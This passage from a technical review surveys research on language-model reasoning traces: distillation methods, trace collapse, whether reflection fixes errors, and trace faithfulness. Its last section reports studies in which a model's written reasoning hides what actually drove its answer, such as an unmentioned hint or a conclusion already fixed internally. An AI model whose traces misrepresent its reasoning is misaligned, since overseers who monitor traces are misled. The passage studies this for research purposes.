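$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{E_i}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. The student comes first, so this is reverse KL. On a mathematics problem the student learns from the mathematics specialist, and on a programming task from the code specialist.

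DeepSeek also computes the exact divergence over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens at every position, instead of scoring only the token that the student drew. Scoring one token takes little compute, but the result is noisy. In the two-token example, the penalty is either −0.59 or 1.61, when the true average is 0.51. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable. Storing all the probabilities for every teacher would take far too much space, so the system saves each teacher's internal activity just before its last step and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them.

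Other developers have adapted the method. Hugging Face lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which also learned from more than ten specialists, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. GLM-5 learned from an earlier version of itself, which restored abilities that later training had weakened. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, a Qwen3.5 model learned a teacher's shorter style of reasoning without losing performance. This addresses the problem of overlong traces without anyone rewriting them.

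### When the training data has no traces

Companies often adapt a reasoning model to their field by training it on questions and answers that contain no traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) show in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* that this can make the model stop writing traces. They fine-tuned four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. The target answers included explanations but had no separate trace. Some versions of the data put an empty pair of "think" tags before the answer, and others left the tags out.

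When the training target contains empty reasoning tags, each example makes the model more likely to close the tags immediately, and when the tags are missing, the model learns to start with the answer. Twist and colleagues measured how often each model still wrote a valid trace, meaning one that was complete, not empty, and separate from the answer. They did not assess the quality of the trace's content.

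On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nvidia's Nemotron-7B stopped writing valid traces with either version of the data. Their accuracy on these questions rose to between 50% and 57%, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the problem. A Llama model distilled from R1 also fell to 0% valid traces with the version without tags, but kept valid traces in 71% of its responses with the empty-tag version. Olmo-3-7B kept about 60% with either version, and most of its failures were unfinished traces.

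The chemistry training with empty tags also hurt Qwen3-8B's mathematics. The model then wrote a valid trace for only 60% of GSM8K problems and solved 80% of the full set. When it wrote a trace, it was right 98% of the time. The responses without one must have been right only about half the time, since $0.6 \times 98\% + 0.4 \times 53\% \approx 80\%$. The model could still reason well, but it had become less likely to do so. Each test used 256 questions and there were two training runs, so small differences are uncertain, but a fall to zero is too large to doubt on those grounds.

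Twist and colleagues prevented much of the collapse by keeping the empty tags in the examples but excluding them from the loss, so training no longer taught the models to leave the trace empty. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B then continued to reason on mathematics and code and kept many more of their traces on chemistry.

GPT-5-mini also wrote traces for the chemistry data. Training on these worked very well for Qwen3-8B and the Llama model, but it was the worst option for Olmo-3-7B, whose share of valid traces on GSM8K fell to 22%. So adding a teacher's traces is not a safe default, even if the only aim is to keep a model reasoning.

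### The model as its own teacher

Self-distillation is another way for a model to learn from answers without losing its long reasoning. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the question and an example answer, while the student's contains only the question. The student writes a response and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. Because the teacher is the same reasoning model, it still favors long reasoning even when the example answer is short.

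The approach depends on the model understanding the example. On a task of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of cases alone and all of them with an example answer in the prompt. The researchers read 50 of the reasoning traces it wrote with the example and found valid reasoning in each, so the model had not merely copied the example.

They then trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions whose answers had no traces:

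| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.2% | 4,612 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 23.5% | 3,273 |
| After self-distillation | 43.7% | 4,180 |

Ordinary fine-tuning shortened the model's responses and made it worse at the task it was learning. Self-distillation improved its performance on the task by 12.5 points and kept most of the response length. Twist and colleagues had trouble preserving models from the same family when training them on a teacher's traces, but they used other tasks and measured validity instead of length, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

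The student has to write a response at every step, which takes about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Small models are also poor at learning from an example in the prompt. On science questions, the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter one. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty turning a model that did not reason at length into one that did, so the method is better at preserving traces than at creating them.

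Their theory uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice. The choice of divergence is separate from the choice of who writes the text, so a method can use either divergence with the student's own text.

### Substitute traces

If a developer has only a teacher's answers, another model can invent traces to go with them, an idea already used in *STaR*. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trains a generator to write such traces in the style of the student's model family. The generator learned from conversations with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, a second model learned to tell the generator's traces from real ones, and the two then trained against each other. These traces can't record how the teacher reached its answer, because the generator never saw the teacher's reasoning.

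Wang trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 programming examples and tested them on two sets of short programming tasks:

| Source of traces | Source of answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| TraceForge | Claude Fable 5 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0% | 24.6% |
| TraceForge | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.2% | 60.1% |
| An earlier method for inventing traces | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7% | 6.6% |

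With Fable 5's answers, the invented traces did better than the real ones. Wang suspects that the family's style is easier for the student to learn. This would agree with REDIST's results, but the evidence is weak. Each row in the table is a single training run, and the gain on HumanEval+ is six problems out of 164. During training, the student with real traces dropped from 66% to 34% and then recovered to 65%, a swing far larger than the gap in the table. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five points where Wang measured it.

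Qwen3.8-Max's own traces are a problem for the explanation. TraceForge imitates their style, yet the real traces produced a much weaker student. Wang attributes this to a less capable teacher and reports that the student increasingly repeated itself in loops. A familiar style evidently isn't enough if the answers or the reasoning behind them are worse. The last two rows share the same answers but differ by more than 50 points, so the quality of an invented trace matters a great deal.

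### Why some developers hide their traces

Anyone who can read a model's traces can use them as training targets. OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's traces, described earlier, included monitoring and competitive advantage. Wang says the industry cites safety and intellectual property, but argues that the real purpose is to protect the leading companies' market position. These motives are compatible, because a developer can want private text for monitoring and also benefit when competitors can't copy it.

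A summary shows the user roughly how the model worked but omits most of the steps. The experiments on shuffled and deleted steps suggest that it would make a poorer training target than the full trace, because students learned most from steps that connected to one another. Other developers can still train on the model's answers, which remain visible. In Wang's experiment, a student learned well from invented traces and Fable 5's answers, so hiding the real traces does not prevent distillation.

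Developers therefore also rely on their terms of service. OpenAI restricts using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic prohibits training competing systems without permission. Wang says TraceForge breaks no provider's terms because its generator learned only from Qwen. But the students in the main experiments trained on answers from Claude and GPT models, and those restrictions may well apply to these answers.

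### The distillation dispute of 2026

These restrictions have become an issue in international politics. Reuters (2026) reports in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* that US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of distilling American models on an industrial scale. American developers also complain that Chinese rivals copy their models. US officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some collection of model output could amount to intellectual property theft.

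Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation from American models has spread from academic experiments to industry. In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. OpenAI did not show o1's raw traces, so this is an early example of training on a reasoning model's answers without its traces. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach is economically appealing because a team can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

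Chinese officials in Chengdu defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is indeed legal and common in many countries, and the open models described above all depend on it. But the defense does not address the narrower complaint about taking output in bulk from companies that forbid its use for distillation. DeepSeek's license, by contrast, allows anyone to train on R1's traces.

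Prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). Those models are open for such use, so this does not settle whether Chinese companies broke anyone's terms, but it complicates the view that only one side copies the other.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents establish that distillation is widespread, but they aren't enough to separate its effect from those of the other factors.

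## Whether reflection corrects mistakes

Reasoning traces contain many doubts and checks, and reasoning models may succeed because these checks catch mistakes. To test this, researchers need to know what a model would have answered without the checks. In many traces, the model writes down an answer long before it stops thinking, so researchers can compare that answer with the final one.

### What happens after the first answer

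Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, made this comparison for eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, some trained by reinforcement learning and others by distillation. They collected 3,427 traces from each model on five sets of mathematics problems. They then used a language model to mark every line that contained a candidate answer, meaning any answer that appears in the trace before the reasoning model gives its final one. People checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94%.

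Kang and colleagues define a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next, and sort reflections by what happens to the answer. If a trace contains the answers 12, 12, 15 and 12, and 12 is right, the first reflection repeats the right answer, the second changes it to a wrong one, and the third changes it back. In the study, over 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens, but raised its accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

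These shares make reflection look worse at correcting mistakes than it is, since most first answers are right and leave nothing to correct. The share of errors that further thinking removes is a fairer measure. It can be worked out from another of the group's tests, in which a small detector model stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it found a candidate answer:

| Test | Stopped at first answer | Full trace | Errors removed by continuing |
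|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

Continuing the reasoning removed about half of the errors on the easiest test, but less than a fifth on AIME and OlympiadBench. Some of this benefit may not come from reflection, because a detector that triggers too early cuts off the first attempt before it is finished.

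Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. On MATH-500 they reached a first candidate answer early and then confirmed it many times, while on AIME they spent more of the trace reaching a first answer. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a second small model to predict from the question whether further reflection might help. Qwen3-8B then stopped at either the first or the third candidate answer, which reduced its token use by 24.5% and its accuracy by 2.9 points.

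### Why training on reflection still helps

If most reflections change nothing, it is unclear why students learn so much from traces full of them. Kang and colleagues investigated this with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each trace at its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that wrote the trace then completed the final answer so that no example ended abruptly. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Because longer traces use more tokens, the set with one candidate answer per trace covered 6,754 problems, and the set with six covered 3,405.

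Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored an average of 4.05 points higher when trained on traces with six candidate answers than on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points, and later corrections for 0.3. The models trained on six answers wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem but took no longer to reach their first answer, so they had become better at solving problems on the first attempt.

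Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with more reflection shows the student several ways to solve the same problem. This is plausible because a model often confirms an answer by deriving it differently, but the experiment did not separate the effect of new methods from that of repetition. The words that introduce a check probably contribute little, since students still did well after researchers deleted the sentences containing them.

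Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

The traces in the cutting experiment mostly confirmed right answers, so a student could hardly learn from them to correct wrong ones. Kang and colleagues therefore took 6,000 problems for which they had two traces from Qwen3-8B, one that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right one. They built five training sets in which the share of correcting traces ranged from none to all. The share made no consistent difference. After a wrong candidate answer, the students' next candidate was right only 4 to 6% of the time, whichever set they had learned from.

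A more targeted method may do better. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) fine-tunes a model on critiques of its own work, keeping only those that pass a check against the known answer. It then uses reinforcement learning with extra rewards for good reflection. This improved accuracy and the quality of corrections. Models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little from the fine-tuning, and according to the paper, a trained model may become too cautious and try to fix valid steps.

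### Changes of strategy

In DeepSeek's "aha moment," a more dramatic kind of reflection, the model drops its approach and finds a better one. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such moments in over a million traces. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and saved checkpoints during training. Each checkpoint attempted its test problems eight times at each of several temperatures. GPT-4o counted a trace as containing a shift if it had both an explicit cue, such as "wait," and a real change of strategy, and its judgments agreed well with people's.

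Shifts appeared in about 6.3% of all traces. For the smallest model, which provided most of the data, traces with a shift were right 2.6% of the time and traces without one 16.4%. This comparison is misleading, because it combines three very different tasks:

| Task | Traces | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
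| Cryptic crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour (sliding blocks) | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

More than four fifths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. The mathematics results are more informative, but part of the gap between traces with and without shifts arises because models change strategy more on problems they find hard. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap in mathematics shrank from 18 points to about 8, and there was no clear difference in crosswords. The remaining gap in mathematics does not show that shifts do harm, because a model has more reason to change strategy when an attempt is already failing.

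Small models and short training seriously limit the study. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and trained for at most 1,000 steps, and their accuracy rose by only 0 to 8 points. R1-Zero, which trained for ten times as long, rarely wrote "wait" in its first 4,000 steps. The study therefore shows that brief training of small models does not produce useful changes of strategy, but it leaves open what longer training of larger models does.

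d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and again found lower accuracy after shifts. However, R1 solved only about 54% of the problems even without a shift, although DeepSeek's smallest distilled student scores 84% on the same set. Something in the setup evidently kept R1 from working normally. The paper also puts R1's rate of shifts at almost 5% in one table and at no more than 0.25% in another, so this check adds little.

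### Reconsidering on request

The same study tested reconsideration prompted from outside. After the model had answered, the researchers ran it again with an added instruction to reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy across all MATH-500 samples rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gain was larger on the fifth of samples where the model had been least certain, as measured by how evenly it spread probability over possible next tokens. Scores rose by half a point on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour.

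In mathematics, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. These were 23% of each group, so the gain was large because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with 80% of its answers right would gain about 5 percentage points from corrections and lose 18 from new errors. A better model would probably change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but the example shows why asking a model to reconsider is risky when it is usually right.

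Random variation between two runs would change as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so it doesn't explain why the second run corrected more answers than it spoiled. Some of the improvement may have come from making another attempt. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of asking the model to reconsider, because every instruction tested included that request.

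### Checks inside the first attempt

Kang and colleagues count as reflection only what follows a first candidate answer, but models also check their work before reaching one. In their graphs of reasoning steps, Lee and colleagues found about three checks on intermediate steps for every check on a final answer. In one trace, the model works out the weight of a chemical group as 31, writes "Wait", recalculates, and gets 16 + 29 = 45. This correction would not count as a reflection under Kang and colleagues' method, though it would make the first answer more likely to be right.

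Lee and colleagues had a Gemini model judge individual steps in such cases. When a model explicitly corrected an intermediate step, the original was right 64% of the time and the replacement 84%. Models used the corrected step to reach a right final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the original.

This is good evidence that early corrections help, though it has limits. The judge rated most of the replaced steps as already correct, so many corrections fixed nothing. The judge also graded each step using only the earlier steps connected to it, and may have missed some errors. The figures cover only the corrections that models made, so they don't measure how many mistakes the models overlooked.

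The model's expressions of confidence were also somewhat informative. On mathematics and science problems, steps were right 78% of the time when the model later commented on them positively, 66% when it sounded unsure, and 46% when it commented negatively. A negative comment was therefore a useful warning, though almost half of the steps that received one were correct.

Many mistakes also do no harm even if the model never corrects them. Lee and colleagues traced each wrong step forward through the graph and found that 80% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 6% contributed to an answer that was still right, and only 14% led to a wrong one. So a model can recover from a mistake by trying something else, without identifying what went wrong.

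Models sometimes recover from an error without correcting it in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted errors into reasoning traces. On altered GSM8K problems, R1 models gave the right final answer in 55 to 78% of cases while the error stayed in the trace, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered in 43% of the GSM8K cases and 82% of the MATH-500 cases. Counting visible corrections can therefore underestimate how often a model recovers, and by more for some models than for others.

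### Why later corrections are harder

In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that timing matters. They took traces from Qwen3-8B with a mistake in the first fifth and inserted a message that something was wrong. When the message came during the model's first solution, the model fixed the mistake 67% of the time. When it came during a later solution, the model fixed the mistake less than 5% of the time, changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic 64% of the time, and refused to change anything 31% of the time.

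In the later solutions, the message also came further from the mistake, after the model had written much more text that depended on the mistake. The drop may therefore be due to this distance as much as to any difference between first and later solutions. Either way, the drop helps explain why local checks can work well while checks on a finished answer mostly repeat that answer.

The model also reflected 62.5% less often in its last solution than in its first, and its reflections became shallower and more often incomplete. This fits the rumination described earlier.

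### When reflection should help in theory

In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) treat a long trace as a search in which the model tries a solution, looks for the mistake, and tries again with the failed attempts still in its context. They ask when this takes fewer attempts than starting over each time.

On a problem with 20 steps and two options at each step, only one of them right, a model that guesses succeeds about once in a million attempts ($2^{20}$ is 1,048,576). If the model instead finds the first wrong step after each failure and never takes it again, it needs at most 21 attempts, because each failure rules out one of the 20 wrong turns along the correct path. Ruling out that step removes every solution that begins the same way, not just the one that failed.

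Finding mistakes late helps far less than finding them early. If the model must eliminate all the mistakes in its last ten steps before it can identify earlier ones, its chance of taking the right first step does not improve for about a thousand attempts. A short delay is tolerable, but the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the distance between the first mistake and the step that the model identifies as wrong.

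Real reflection is unreliable, so the theory lets each criticism make a step less likely without forbidding it. In

$$\ell(a) = \ell_0(a) - \eta\, n(a),$$

$\ell_0(a)$ is the original score of step $a$, $n(a)$ is the number of times reflection has rejected it, and $\eta$ is the weight of one rejection. In a simplified model, reflection marks the first wrong step with probability $p$ and otherwise the last right one. The best weight is then

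$$\eta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $p$ is 0.75, each rejection divides the step's odds by three. If $p$ is 0.5, the criticism is no better than a coin toss, so its weight is zero. In this theory, approving a wrong step is worse than rejecting a correct one, because making a wrong step more likely always lowers the chance of success. Search can still succeed after a limited number of mistaken rejections, each of which only requires extra attempts.

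The theory also assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has rejected. Wolf and colleagues found that real models do return to rejected steps and get stuck in loops, which they think cause many failed traces. Their theoretical results therefore describe what reflection could achieve under good conditions.

In small experiments by Wolf and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct could often identify the exact step where a single mistake had been inserted into an arithmetic or equation-solving chain. They also cut AIME 2025 traces from two small distilled R1 models about every 1,000 tokens and measured how often the model succeeded when it continued from each point. In successful traces of the smaller model, most self-corrections hardly changed its chances of success and some lowered them, but a few raised them a great deal. Self-corrections can therefore have a low average benefit even if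 a few of them decide the outcome.

### Right answers that models abandon

Reflection can also make an answer worse. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "answer drift" for a trace that contains the right answer but ends with a wrong one. The paper also reports that, in one model with 4 billion parameters, wrong traces repeated calculations more than right ones of similar length, except among the longest traces.

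Ordinary GRPO penalizes the whole of such a trace, including the good reasoning that led to the right answer. Lee, Dai and colleagues instead divide the trace at its candidate answers:

- Text before the first candidate answer gets weak positive credit in a trace that drifts, even though the final answer is wrong.
- Text between candidates gets positive credit if it leads to a right answer, with less credit for each repeated confirmation.
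- Text that leads to a wrong candidate gets a penalty, which in the standard version can grow to three times its starting size the longer the text continues.

The method is called DASH. Adding it to Dr. GRPO, the corrected version of GRPO described earlier, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on four mathematics tests from 58.1% to 59.5%. When DASH was added to ordinary GRPO, this model gained half a point, a 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.5 points and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.1 points. DASH also made the 4-billion-parameter model more likely to recover after a wrong candidate answer.

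The evidence is less clear on AIME 2025, which had the highest drift rate. Adding the method to Dr. GRPO lowered the score there from 50.3% to 47.5%. The method also needs traces that state candidate answers explicitly and problems with known answers.

Researchers still disagree about how often reflection spoils answers. Jiang and colleagues compared first solutions with later ones from five models on AIME 2025. Among cases where at least one of the two was wrong, the answer changed from right to wrong in 13 to 19% and from wrong to right in only 4 to 7%. In Kang and colleagues' data, final answers were slightly better than first ones. The results may differ partly because Jiang and colleagues compared whole alternative solutions, whereas Kang and colleagues also counted brief checks of the same solution.

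Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, report a turning point at about 7,000 tokens on AIME, beyond which a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Their counts can't be right as described. They say each count includes all changes from a given length up to 16,000 tokens, so the totals should fall as the starting length rises, but the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones rises from 31 to 83. The turning point therefore deserves little weight. The study of stopping points described earlier is better evidence that accuracy can fall late in a trace.

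### Tests on newer models

Most of this work uses small or older models, partly because the developers of the leading models hide their raw traces. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing frontier models. It covers eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The test uses 400 rebus puzzles, 300 in Chinese and 100 in English, in which pictures or the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. Solving one often requires reinterpreting a clue, so these puzzles give models more opportunity to revise earlier reasoning than most mathematics problems do.

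Six of the models show how much the results vary. The answer columns cover only traces in which both a first and a final answer were visible:

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned | Average visible trace, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 15.9% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 105 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 19.4% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 310 |
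| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 42.8% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 1,492 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 55.3% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 19,205 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 58.4% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 1,311 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 85.6% | 86.4% | 15.8% | 1.8% | 13,898 |

All eleven models ended with more right answers than they started with, gaining between 0.6 and 11.4 points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected more than a fifth of its wrong first answers, so newer models can do considerably better than the students in Kang and colleagues' experiments, at least on these puzzles.

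The comparison between models is much less reliable. An average of 105 characters is a sentence or two, far too short to be a reasoning model's full working, so the figures for models with hidden traces are weak evidence of how they check their work. Selection also distorts the results. Doubao was right 86% of the time on the traces that qualified for the table but only 41% of the time on all 400 puzzles.

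Guo and colleagues also examined where revision fails, scoring each model's reasoning at each stage by whether its preferred answer was right, whether it had found the necessary clues, and whether the answer fitted the clues. Depending on the model, 8 to 60% of the improvements found while exploring were lost in later reasoning. In 33 to 67% of the traces where a model identified a conflict between its answer and the clues, no effective revision followed. Identifying a mistake and acting on it are evidently separate abilities. Language models made most of these judgments, and they agreed with each other on about nine traces in ten.

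In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues tested whether having its earlier reasoning in context makes a model less likely to correct a mistake. They started from points where two Qwen models had a wrong answer and evidence against it. Each model then continued with either its earlier reasoning in context or only the puzzle and a standard note of the evidence and the conflict.

| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
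|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | In view | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | Removed | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | In view | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | Removed | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Without their earlier reasoning, both models gave up the wrong answer far more often, but they usually replaced it with another wrong one. One model reached the right answer in five more cases, and the other in two more. Removing the reasoning also caused more errors where the models had been right, so a fresh start is useful mainly when there is independent reason to think the current answer is wrong.

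## Whether the trace shows how the answer was reached

Suppose a model gets a chemistry question with four options and a note that a professor favors option B. The model writes a page of chemistry that arrives at B, then answers B. The answer may depend on that page, so that different working would have led to a different option. Even then, the note may have tipped the model towards B without the model mentioning it. A model may also mention the professor in a trace that made no difference to the answer, because it would have followed the professor without writing anything.

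Researchers usually call accurate reporting faithfulness. Some use the same word for dependence, so two studies of "faithfulness" can measure different things.

### Skipping, cutting and editing the trace

The simplest way to test whether an answer depends on the trace is to leave the trace out. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, filled the thinking section with a sentence stating that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to its answer. On MATH-500, having a trace raised accuracy by about 10% for three students distilled from R1 and by about 5% for R1 itself. The prompt still asked for step-by-step reasoning, though, so a model without a trace could do its working in the answer, and the test probably understates how much written working matters.

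A finer version cuts the trace partway and makes the model answer from what it has written so far. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, did this before the first step and after each step, using multiple-choice questions on subjects such as common sense and graduate-level science. The final answer differed from the initial one in 65% of cases for models distilled from R1, 24% for Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, which the study classes as full reasoning models, and 25% for ordinary instruction-following models.

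Heavy dependence on the trace does not show that a model reasons better, since the ordinary models often matched the students' final accuracy. The students started out much less certain, which left more uncertainty to resolve during the trace. They had also learned almost entirely from examples with traces, which may have made them worse at answering immediately.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have considered other options and returned to its first choice. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore tracked the probability of the final answer at each step. It mostly stayed flat in the ordinary models, but in the students it often rose sharply near the end of the trace, frequently at the last step. The researchers take this rise as a sign that the whole trace was necessary. But a trace tends to state its conclusion in the last step, and the model then only has to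 copy it.

Other researchers edit the trace and check whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues added mistakes to traces, paraphrased traces and replaced them with filler. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites this work as evidence that traces may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, treats a trace as weak evidence about the underlying computation if such edits hardly affect the answer. However, an unchanged answer can mean either that the model ignored the trace or that it recovered from the inserted mistake. As described earlier, R1 models often reached the right answer on altered GSM8K problems while the error stayed in the trace.

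### Which sentences matter

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured dependence one sentence at a time. They used DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter Qwen student and ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

In one experiment, researchers first stopped the model at every sentence and forced it to answer. By this measure, calculations mattered most, because each new result changed the answer the model would give at that point. But once a model has decided to do a calculation, the result may already be determined, in which case the important step is the decision.

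To capture this, the researchers removed a sentence and everything after it, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. If the model simply wrote the same sentence again, the comparison would show nothing, so they counted only continuations in which the replacement had a different meaning. The importance of sentence $S$ is

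$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big],$$

where $A$ is the final answer when $S$ stays, $A'$ is the final answer when the model writes $T$ instead, and $T \not\approx S$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. If the model ends with the right answer 80% of the time with $S$ and 40% of the time without it, and there is only one wrong answer, the importance is

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 0.38.$$

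The measure is zero if $S$ makes no difference. By this measure, plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, mattered more than calculations or recalled facts.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first heads toward 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the right answer is 19. The model's chance of ending with the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply in sentence 13, when it starts to convert the number to decimal. Making the model answer right after that sentence doesn't reveal this rise, because it hasn't finished the conversion. It later gets 419,430 as the decimal value and 19 as the number of binary digits, notices the conflict with 20, rechecks its arithmetic, and explains the missing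 leading zero.

The researchers also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much this changed the probabilities of later text. The results agreed with the resampling in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

These results are compatible with the finding that most reflection changes nothing. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems with uncertain outcomes and left out every sentence written after the model had converged on an answer, so their results show which sentences matter while the answer is still open. Much of the reflection described earlier comes after that point.

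### Reading the answer from inside the model

If the model settles on its answer early, its internal activity may reveal this. Researchers look for such signs with a probe, a small program trained to predict the final answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simple probe for yes-or-no questions. It averages the activations just before the trace begins, separately for questions the model goes on to answer with yes and with no:

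$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}.$$

For a new question, the more closely the activations point in the direction of $\mathbf{w}$, the more the probe favors yes.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used a more flexible probe that can draw on the whole trace so far. They tested R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly require recall, and on the harder GPQA Diamond. At each point in the trace, they compared the probe with a forced answer and with a language model that read the text so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer.

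On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted R1's final choice well from the start, long before the reader could. On GPQA Diamond, which is harder, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improved, where zero means they improved at the same rate. For R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model showed some gap between the probe and the reader even on hard questions. The probe was trained only on MMLU questions, which might have weakened it on GPQA Diamond, but forced answering needs no training and gave nearly the same results for R1.

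One question asks what "New World Order" meant. Before the trace began, the probe predicted R1's eventual answer with over 90% confidence. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python code, however, the probe first predicted an answer that fits Python 2, and R1 argued for it. R1 then pointed out that the question specified Python 3, and both the trace and the probe changed to another answer.

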